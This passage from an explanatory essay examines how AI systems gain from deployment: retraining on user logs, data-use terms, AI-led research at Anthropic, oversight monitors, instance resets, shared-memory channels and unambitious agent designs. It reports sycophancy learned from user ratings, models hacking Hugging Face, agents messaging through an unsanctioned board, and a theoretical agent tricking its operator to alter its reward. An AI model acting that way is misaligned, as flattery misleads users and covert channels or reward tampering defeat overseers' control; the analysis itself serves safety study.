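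Pooling feedback from many users matters most when the feedback is noisy. Suppose that users keep 80% of Composer's edits and an update raises this by a relative 2.28%, to 81.8%. By a standard calculation, a test would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A firm whose staff request 50 edits a day would need nearly ten months to collect both sets. Cursor could do it far sooner with feedback from all its users, and Jackson and colleagues confirm that their training needs large batches to make progress.

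Drexler also remarks that an instance "does not learn from 'its own' experience". In a system like Cursor's, the training program uses records from many instances to produce new weights. By the time these are deployed, a short-lived instance that contributed records has probably ended. A new instance starts with lessons that came almost entirely from sessions other than its own.

The company may even have an instance act in a way that worsens that instance's own results. Reinforcement learning needs some variety in the model's actions, because training can't reveal that an unusual action works unless some instance tries it. One user may get a poor suggestion so that later users get better ones. Drexler therefore warns against treating a reward as something an agent receives and values, since its purpose is to guide the training program. On this view, broken calls could become common without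 any instance of Composer wanting to protect its score.

Local learning has also proved useful, although Drexler did not underestimate the speed of central learning or the value of copying. The bank experiment showed that an agent can get better at recurring tasks by using notes, while its weights stay the same. A firm can therefore combine a model trained on everyone's experience with a file that contains only the firm's own.

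### The company that collects the logs

The developer who gains from retraining can be a different company from the one that built the original model. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor, which had the users, trained that model further on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

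Moonshot doesn't get access to users' sessions by publishing its model's weights. Cursor receives its users' requests because they pass through its servers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, this is true even when customers supply their own access key for another company's model. So the application company can collect the usage data, while the maker of the base model gets only what others choose to share or publish.

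It is less clear how much of Composer's improvement came from users. The A/B results concern Composer 1.5, not the Kimi-based versions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5. It describes two changes in training: written feedback to the model during reinforcement learning, and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Much of the improvement from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 may therefore have come from synthetic tasks rather than customers' work.

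Developers can also use logs to train a different model from the one that produced them. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says that Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of interactions between Cursor's users and its agents. When the model came out in July 2026, customers could also get it directly from SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Training on Cursor's usage data could therefore help people who had never used Cursor.

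SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as Cursor announced. Customers' settings and contracts still limit how the logs may be used under the new owner, but customers can't easily check those limits from outside. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on an internal inquiry around the time of the acquisition. The inquiry does not prove that confidential data reached SpaceX, but it shows that even Cursor's own staff needed to investigate where the data had gone.

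### Whose logs the developer may use

OpenAI and Anthropic treat consumers and business customers differently. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern its services for individuals, allow the company to train on users' content unless they opt out.

Separate business terms cover ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which firms use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The table lists the main rules as of late 2026 and includes Cursor's for comparison.

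| Service | May the company train on sessions? | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, by default | Opt out, for new conversations only |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and the API | No, by default | Opt in to sharing data |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those plans | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Change the setting at any time |
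| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | No, by default | Send feedback, which Anthropic may use |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode on | No | Turn Privacy Mode off |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode off | Yes | Turn Privacy Mode on |

Opting out of training covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. A user who opts out after a year has therefore already supplied a year of possible training data. Even if OpenAI deleted the old logs, anything a model had already learned from them would remain in its weights. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for training on the full environment it works in, and OpenAI warns that the ordinary ChatGPT setting does not change that control.

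In August 2025, Anthropic started asking consumers for permission to train on their sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* stresses that users who don't want it have to object. If users allow training, Anthropic now keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The changes didn't apply to customers under its commercial terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, again covers only consumer accounts.

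Business customers have stronger protection because their contract provides it. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer keeps its rights in the input and receives any rights OpenAI has in the model's output. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces another clause that bars OpenAI from using customer content to develop or improve its services "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". The training clause matters more here than the ownership clause, because a firm could own all the text of a session and still have no claim on a model trained on it.

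Some businesses may want to let the developer train on their logs. OpenAI invites API customers to share their inputs, outputs and evaluation data, and lets them decide separately for each project. The wholesaler could share sessions about its old stock-control program, in the hope that the next version of the model would handle the program better, and keep sessions about prices private. Its competitors could use the improved model too.

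These rules can treat identical sessions differently. If the wholesaler's clerk works out the closed-order trick in a personal ChatGPT account with the default settings, OpenAI may train on the conversation, but if she uses the firm's Enterprise account, it may do so only if the firm has opted in. The logs a developer can train on therefore overrepresent personal accounts relative to large firms' business accounts, though the work done on business accounts is often what the developer most wants to learn.

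When a product uses several companies' models, its own terms also apply. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may train on a user's code, prompts and editing actions, and may also send prompts to the outside developer whose model the user selects. One session could then leave usable records with two companies. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor relies on agreements that bar outside developers from storing the data or training on it, with exceptions such as records kept to investigate abuse.

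### How much more data helps

The data flywheel gives a developer a lasting advantage only if one customer's data makes the product better for others. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes *across-user learning*, in which a firm pools its customers' data to improve the product for all of them, from *within-user learning*, in which it uses a customer's history to improve the product for that customer.

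Across-user learning makes a product with many users attractive even to a new customer, who benefits from everyone else's data on the first day. Within-user learning doesn't help a new customer, but it makes leaving after a year harder, because a competitor would have to learn the customer's habits from the beginning. The wholesaler can take much of this within-user learning to a competitor if it keeps its notes in its own folder, but not if the developer keeps the learning in an adapter or a private store.

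Composer and Tab mostly learn across users, but Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Such a version could learn a firm's coding conventions, which would be useless or even harmful elsewhere. Using it would also make the firm more dependent on Cursor, unless the contract gave the firm a right to the logs or the resulting weights.

Pooled training is poorly suited to the wholesaler's more unusual lessons. If its afternoon session contained 100,000 tokens and the training cycle used five billion, the session would make up 0.002% of the data. O'Neill found that a model needed varied practice to use a new fact and often lost access to it during later training. One mention of how to reopen a closed order would probably have little effect on the model. A habit that helps in thousands of sessions, such as checking that an export is complete,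 is much more likely to last. The developer would then gain the general habit through retraining, while the wholesaler would still have the method for reopening orders in its notes.

Even useful data brings smaller gains as it accumulates. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's forecasts of demand for its products. A longer sales history improved the forecasts for a product, but the gains shrank as the history grew. Adding more products to the same product line mostly did not help. The first result resembles within-user learning, and the second shows that pooling data does not always help. But forecasting sales is a narrow task, and a language model may transfer more from one customer's problem to another's.

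Diminishing returns limit a leader's advantage. If errors fall along an 80% curve, as costs did in the illustration of Wright's law, a competitor with half as much data would always make 25% more errors than the leader. Customers would notice the difference if the competitor failed at 25% of tasks and the leader at 20%, but if the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%, many might choose the cheaper product. The advantage would last longer on rare or difficult tasks, where even the leader has little data.

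The last step in the loop, from a better model to more use, has the least evidence. Cursor reports rapid growth in use but does not show that the improvements from user feedback caused it. Some customers may have come for the lower price. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, tasks in one coding benchmark cost $0.44 on average with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Composer 2.5 scored slightly lower.

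### When users reward flattery

More feedback can also make a model worse if users reward the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an update had made its model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The ratings were therefore one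 of several contributing causes.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Its automatic evaluations looked good, a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. An A/B test can't detect sycophancy if it measures the same approval that the training rewards. Cursor's count of dissatisfied messages has a similar weakness. Its count of edits that stay in the code is somewhat better, because users have to work with the code they keep.

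A thumbs-up records how a user felt at the end of a reply, often before they could find out whether the advice was good. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge finished work. This feedback should help with code that visibly fails, but it would help less with a business plan whose faults take a year to appear or a stock export that looks complete but isn't.

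OpenAI could undo its mistake because it still had the earlier version and controlled which version ChatGPT used. The users whose ratings had helped shape the update had no such control. Restoring the earlier version also removed the update's other changes, including any improvements.

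## When the developer's gain returns in the next model

It is hard to say what the AI itself gains from retraining, because training a new version of a model leaves the old one unchanged. Suppose the wholesaler has used version 4 of a model for a year, and the developer trains version 5 partly on the wholesaler's sessions. Version 5 checks every export for a missing last line from its first day, but version 4, if anyone still runs it without notes, makes the same mistake it always did.

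Many customers would say that the AI has improved, since both versions have the same name and do the same job. On this view, the AI learned from its work much as a person does, but with a delay. Someone who counts the versions as two separate AIs would say that a company used records from one product to build another.

### What depends on calling it the same AI

Most practical questions have the same answer either way. The developer can copy, delete or withhold version 5. Safety tests of version 4 still apply to version 4's weights, and the wholesaler's claim on the result still depends on its contract.

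The AI seems to have gained nothing from its work if the label covers only version 4, but something if it covers both versions. The label could also affect behaviour, because a system that treated its successor's skill as its own might have a reason to help produce that skill.

The simplest answer is that the gain belongs to the developer alone. Drexler supports this by describing AI research as a set of tasks. As developers automate more of them, the technology can improve faster and faster without any agent rewriting itself. Drexler contrasts this with the older picture of a single opaque agent improving itself. In his account, agents are products of the research, and progress doesn't depend on them. Version 4 supplied records for version 5 much as cars on the road supply data for next year's model without learning anything themselves.

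Another answer is that the gain goes to the model family, meaning a line of successive versions. This matches how people talk, but the boundaries of a family are unclear. Composer 2 shares a name with Composer 1.5, but it began with the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Grok 4.5 has a different name, but its training data included sessions between Cursor's users and Cursor's agents. Tracing a family by name, weights or experience therefore gives different results. A developer can also train a coding version and a medical version from the same checkpoint. Because these differ from each other, they can't both be the same model as the original. A family can also improve without any member improving, just as a school's exam results can rise because each year's pupils had better teaching than the last.

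A third possibility is that the gain matters to the earlier model only if its successor shares its goals. The founder of a charity may care how skilled the next director is, even though she gains no skill herself, because the director will continue her work. That skill doesn't help her if the director plans to close the charity. Similarly, a model that wanted some lasting result would have a reason to welcome a more capable successor that wanted the same result, but a model whose only aim was to finish today's export would not.

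Current models may or may not have goals beyond their present task. If they do, a successor could share those goals for harmless reasons, since a developer normally tries to give both versions the same intended behaviour. The danger is that both versions share a goal the developer didn't intend and hasn't noticed. Every improvement in version 5 would then also serve that goal, and version 4 would have had a reason to contribute to those improvements.

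The developer-only answer is right about who holds the gain, because the developer controls both sets of weights. It leaves open whether version 4 would have a reason to seek the gain, since that depends on its goals. The family answer is a convenient shorthand but helps little with either question.

### Improvement from inputs and improvement by designers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI system can gain new capabilities. It can improve because of the inputs it receives, such as messages, files and search results, or because its designers intervene, for instance by training it further or producing a new version.

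Carlsmith thinks new capabilities matter because they make new plans practical. A man who learns to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve it. An AI system that behaves well today might behave differently once it can do more, so keeping it safe may require controlling how much it can learn from its inputs.

Carlsmith thinks this is easier when the weights stay fixed, since they determine how the model responds to its inputs. But people may want systems that learn while they work and remember earlier events. It could be difficult to predict what such systems will learn to do, especially if nobody understands well how they work.

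Fixed weights are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a model can still get much better results when its input includes a file of notes, as GPT-4o did on the Game of 24. A developer that wants to limit improvement from inputs therefore has to control the memory store as well.

Carlsmith counts a system as aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow it to receive. He treats designers' interventions as a separate problem because retraining changes the system itself and so is not an input. A model could therefore meet the standard even if some further training would make it dangerous. Carlsmith still thinks designers must eventually make sure that their interventions don't produce a version that seeks power in unintended ways. He also expects strong incentives to keep making the most advanced systems more capable, so a method that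 keeps today's model safe by limiting its abilities may not work for its successors.

The same session can contribute to both kinds of improvement. The wholesaler's session was an input to version 4 and left its weights unchanged. When the developer trained version 5 on the log, the same text became material for a designer's intervention. Even if a safeguard completely stopped version 4 from learning during use, version 5 would still learn the lesson from the log. Preventing a bad lesson from passing to the next version requires checking which logs the developer selects, what the training rewards and how the new version behaves.

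Carlsmith's distinction is less clear for a product like Composer. Cursor's retraining counts as an intervention by designers, but it takes only hours, and nobody needs to consider any particular lesson. To a customer, this looks much like a system learning from its inputs. For safety, it matters more whether anyone examines the new version carefully before people use it.

### When the model does the developer's research

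So far the model has done the work and the developer has decided what to build from it. Those roles are harder to separate when the work is AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Anthropic's models now do much of this work.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives that figure for August, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. "Leads" corresponds to AL4. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) quotes the company as saying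 that Claude can complete most of such a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

Anthropic rated itself by having its own models make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A model that overestimated its own contribution could inflate the result. The company also stated that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research and development it measured. Full autonomy would mean that, without human involvement, Claude finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution.

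METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risks, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that human researchers were still in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

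Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

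If McCandlish is right, part of the gain is in Anthropic's research methods rather than in any model's weights. A competitor could use those methods without a copy of Claude. Similarly, the organisation that ran the car plant kept the lessons its workers had discovered. Claude may have helped find a better way to train models, but Anthropic decides who can learn about it and which model will benefit.

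The 26% therefore describes who does the work and doesn't mean Claude has 26% of the control. An engineer can design most of a product without owning it or deciding whether the company sells it. The developer, not the model, still controls the weights, logs and methods, even though the work itself is now less clearly divided between them.

The distinction would blur further if the model helped decide what its successor should be like. Suppose version 4 chooses the sessions for training version 5, writes the rules for rewarding it and designs its tests. Version 4 could then influence whether version 5 shares its goals, perhaps without anyone intending it. An undetected bias might lead version 4 to favour the same behaviour at all three steps. Neither the 26% figure nor METR's findings show that this has happened. The risk depends on which tasks the model leads, so leading a small share of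 the work that includes those three tasks could matter more than leading a large share made up of routine coding.

The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considered in June 2026. Progress could stall, AI could make research much more efficient while people still control its direction, or AI could fully improve itself. Anthropic saw itself heading toward the second, in which a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. The developer would still clearly hold the gain in that case. If AI fully improved itself, the developer might still own the computers but have little say in what the next version learned.

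### What the developer's veto shows

A developer can stop experience from becoming skill by discarding the logs, leaving them out of training, or delaying or cancelling the new version. Version 4 has no right to demand that its experience be used. Developers sometimes do stop this process. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

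However, a veto alone doesn't prove who holds the gain. The wholesaler can refuse to let the developer train on its sessions, and a government could ban a release, but neither would then have the skill. The developer can both withhold the skill and use it. The Indian Express reports that unreleased internal models caused the acceleration METR described. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

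Cancelling a release can deny customers a skill while the developer keeps benefiting from it. To give up the skill, the developer would also have to stop using the model internally. Even deleting the weights would not remove the code the model had already written or the research methods it had helped find.

A developer loses most of its veto if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, since it can't recall the copies. Competition also weakens the veto, because a developer that cancels a model can lose customers to competitors selling similar skills. *When AI builds itself* calls for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a mechanism would make it easier for a developer to stop without giving up its place to a competitor.

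The developer also needs to understand what it is approving. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing code and 20 of reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and review accounts for 71% of them. Even instant writing would make the project only five times as fast. Any further gain would require shortening the review or giving it to AI, but people need the review to decide whether to use their veto.

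People already see only a small part of what Anthropic's agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases, as Mint reports. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it makes them depend on software to find the cases they need to see.

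Outside evaluators could look for problems that the company's own systems miss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. They would need to assess a new version themselves, because a report written by version 4 could leave out the same problems that its tests missed. If staff approve version 5 mainly because version 4 recommends it, version 4 has made much of the decision, even though the developer can still refuse.

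## What resetting each instance prevents and what it leaves open

A developer worried about what its AI systems learn during deployment can make each one start every task from the same saved state. Drexler (2015) proposed this in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* as a way to use very capable systems without letting them accumulate knowledge about the world.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

Drexler assumed a difficult situation. AI systems can already improve other AI systems, nobody understands what goes on inside them, and commercial pressure means that people will use them anyway. He wanted interim measures that would buy time for better ones. A developer would first produce a learner with as little stored knowledge as possible, then teach it one speciality, such as designing circuits. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can describe a system.)

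An AI system that designs circuits doesn't need to know about politics or geography, but thousands of requests might reveal a good deal about who is asking and why. Drexler proposed restarting the system from a checkpoint for each task, so that it knows no more at the ten-thousandth request than at the first. He pointed out that this is also good engineering practice, because a system that always starts from the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

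He also described a more relaxed policy, under which the system keeps some of its finished work but nothing else from its tasks. It could catalogue theorems, digital circuits and new mechanical designs for later use. In his sketch of an engineering system, a component called a curator stores designs that are new and perform well, and other components search the catalogue before starting a new design. The system then gets better at engineering without keeping its conversations with customers.

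Drexler wanted the catalogue to hold each product in a compact, standard form. If a system could write the same circuit in 256 equivalent ways, its choice among them could carry eight bits of information unrelated to the circuit. Converting every circuit to one standard form would remove those bits, but the choice of which circuits to submit could still carry some information.

At the wholesaler, the strict policy would give every instance the original weights and an empty folder. The relaxed policy might keep a script that counts the lines in an export and discard the session that produced it. People can use a proof-checking program to confirm a theorem without trusting whoever wrote the proof, but they can check the trick for reopening closed orders only by trying it in the stock-control program. Many office lessons have to be tested this way, so the relaxed policy suits mathematics and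 engineering better than order processing.

Drexler did not think these techniques could ensure safety on their own. Someone could combine several safe specialists into a system with much broader abilities than any of them.

### Which channels a reset closes

An ordinary language model already works somewhat like Drexler's restarted systems, because its weights stay fixed during use. But the product around it may keep logs, profiles and documents, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out.

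*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines memory as any lasting state that a system writes at one time and that later systematically affects the model's output. This includes outside documents and the results of tool calls if they get back into the model's input, so the definition helps identify everything a reset would have to deal with. To close any of these channels, an operator has to prevent the writing, erase the result or stop later instances from reading it.

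| Channel | Does a reset close it? | What else the operator would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the instance | Yes | Make sure that no software saves a summary |
| Weights updated during use | Only if it restores the original weights | Remove any adapter trained since |
| Memory files | Only if it erases them too | Clear caches and automatic notes |
| Logs kept by the developer | No | Get the developer to delete them or leave them out of training |
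| Code, documents and other finished work | No | Hide or undo the work |
| Messages to other running instances | No | Separate the instances, or stop them all together |
| Published text that enters training data | No | Rely on developers to filter it out |

The context normally disappears with the instance, but some newer systems save what they learn as lists of numbers instead of text. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes stores like these that persist across context resets. An operator can't check such a store by reading it, as they could a notes file, so they might clear all the text and wrongly believe that the system was back at its starting point.

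The wholesaler has no control over the developer's logs. Once the developer has trained a new version on them, every reset restores a state that already includes some of the lessons from deployment. Resetting therefore holds skill constant only while the developer keeps the same checkpoint in service.

### Finished work as a memory

An instance that repairs the wholesaler's export script leaves the repaired script behind, perhaps with a comment explaining that the old program drops the last line. The next instance to open the file learns about the bug in seconds. The script serves as a memory even though nobody intended it as one, and a search for memory files would miss it.

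Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a mathematical account of this effect. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. If H is a history of observations that contains an artifact, there is a shorter history H′, with one observation removed, such that

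I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

where I measures how much the history reveals about what comes next. The agent can forget that observation and still predict just as well, because the artifact already implies it.

In experiments by Martin and colleagues, simple learning agents had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward than an agent with 64 that saw no path. This comparison is weak evidence of memory, because the researchers drew the path, and a marked path would help even an agent with no past. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to a trail of its own footprints, and the researchers report evidence of the effect there too. They stress that the agents came to rely on paths without intending to use them as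 memory. However, these agents kept their learned weights between attempts, so the experiments do not test how much a trail helps an agent that has forgotten everything else.

Software projects use the same effect deliberately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that coordinate through a shared code repository, where one agent adds code and another reads and extends it. Biologists call this stigmergy and see it in insects such as ants, which leave scent trails for one another. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), scheduled agents run much of a software project this way. Some look for faults and file reports, some propose repairs, and others review and merge the repairs. Resetting every agent after each run would leave the reports and repairs in place, so the next agents could continue from there.

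To close this channel completely, an operator would have to undo the work each night, but then there would be no point in doing the work. An operator can close it partly, for example by removing comments that a program doesn't need. The agents in *Instant Software Factories* are told to ignore instructions in any content they retrieve. That rule may protect an agent from a planted command, but it isn't meant to stop the agent from learning a useful fact.

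A lesson can spread much further through published text. If the clerk posts the closed-order trick on a public forum, the wholesaler cannot recall the copies, and a developer may later collect the page as training data. Models from companies that never dealt with the wholesaler could then learn the trick, although a single post would probably have little effect on their weights. An instance that can search the web could find the post much sooner.

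### Messages between instances that overlap

A reset ends one instance at a time, but a large deployment may have thousands running at once. Suppose each instance runs for an hour and a new one starts every half hour. If each passes a lesson to the next before it ends, the lesson can last for months. To stop this, the operator would have to shut down every instance at the same time and clear any storage they share, or keep the instances isolated from the start.

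Instances can pass information along without knowing that other instances exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a small store where they could save and read values. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, one could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the other that the digits of 659838 add up to 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, which neither could compute alone.

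When the agents shared the store, both members of the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, the result was 0 of 50 both times. Typically, an agent saved its own half, checked the store again, found a value it had not written and used it. This doesn't show that the agents intended to communicate, because the entries carried no author's name and an agent could have taken them for its own saved work.

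Without the routine advice to check the workspace again before submitting, GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries in 1 run of 50 instead of all 50. They still looked at the store when they started, but stopped looking before the other agent had written anything. An operator could therefore open such a channel with an instruction that seems unrelated to communication. When the researchers placed the missing value in the store beforehand, all four models they tested retrieved it, so models could probably also retrieve one left by an earlier instance. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating any storage that agents share and logging its use.

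This has also happened outside a controlled experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned board.

### Learning before the reset comes

Even if an operator closed every channel in the table, an instance could still learn during its own task, as the wholesaler's instance did over one afternoon. A reset limits how long that learning can continue.

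That limit is tight for a task of a few minutes but loosens as tasks grow longer. An instance that works for three days on one migration of the wholesaler's records may run into the same bug hundreds of times. On the 80% curve used earlier, if the first job costs 100, the tenth costs 48 and the hundredth costs 23. An operator that resets after every task may therefore allow much more learning than it did a year before, because it now assigns longer tasks. Resetting after a fixed amount of work would keep the limit steady but interrupt long jobs.

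The software may also have to shorten a long session before the context window fills up. It then writes a summary and continues from that, so the summary serves as a memory file. If the next task starts with the same summary, no reset has taken place, even if the step is labeled a reset.

Current models don't learn everything well within a session. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models on learning that people do without deliberate recall, such as picking up a procedure or coming to avoid something. None scored above 66% overall. The models scored 75.0% on acquiring a preference but only 17.6% on learning to hold back, so an instance may repeat a failed action even though the failure is still in its context. Developers would be glad to remove this weakness from the particular models that have it, so it is not a safeguard.

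### Forgetting is different from not caring

A reset limits what an instance knows about earlier tasks, but it doesn't determine whether the instance cares about later ones. A patient who loses her memory every night can still care about tomorrow and leave herself notes, and a temporary worker with an excellent memory may not care what happens after the job ends.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent that resembles the temporary worker. It remembers everything from its earlier episodes and uses this to improve, but it seeks reward only within the current one. At step j of episode i, it chooses its actions to maximise

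V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | h ]

Here r(i, j) is the reward at that step, m is the number of steps in an episode, and E is the average the agent expects. The history h covers all earlier episodes and the current one so far, but the sum of rewards stops at the end of the current episode. The agent can therefore have a large retained gain and no reason to work for a larger one in the next episode.

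The design also limits what the agent can affect. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types back observations and rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then it has received all the reward it was trying to get, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

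Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn what its reward is, and it might conclude that the reward is whatever number is stored in its computer. If nobody had ever tampered with the computer's memory, past experience could not rule this theory out. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number.

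To make the agent reject such theories, the design gives each possible model of the world a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to make predictions during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about a thousandth. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward must track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room.

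The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, which makes the agent far too demanding to run. Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The main evidence for the memory assumption is a leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments, which fits the assumption but is far from establishing it.

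The result also holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the early period. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, offers only informal arguments about that period. One is that the agent would soon learn that its reward stops when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Even a harmless agent could give the operator a convincing wrong answer, because it earns reward for whatever the operator accepts.

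The wholesaler couldn't use the sealed room in Cohen and colleagues' design, because its instances have to change orders and send messages while they work. The room ensures that an instance's influence on the outside world comes too late to affect its reward. Without the room, an instance can affect the world during its task, including the people and files that determine how well the task seems to go. Any indifference to later tasks would then have to come from how the developer trained the model.

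### When selection favours later rewards

Training a model only on immediate results may not produce that indifference. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
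|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained their agents on the current round's reward alone, so the agents should have learned to defect, and they did when trained with a standard method.

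The result changed when the researchers also selected among the agents. They trained agents side by side in populations and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth of each population with copies from the best-performing fifth. Many of the populations then learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still ignored the future. This happened because cooperative agents did better over time, so the selection process copied them.

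This happened even when selection took place after every round, so agents were never compared over a longer period. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is receiving the benefit, so it appears to perform well. A similar correlation caused errors in Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action. Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection.

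Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they called context swapping. They moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. They also tested swapping in a simulated news service, where the program's score depended on predicting which articles users would click. Selection improved the predictions faster but also produced larger changes in users' interests, and swapping did not prevent those changes.

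These tiny programs in artificial environments show that training each agent and selecting between agents can favour different things, but they don't establish how a large language model would behave. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a related distinction between the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as one conversation, and the incentivized episode, the period over which training puts pressure on the model.

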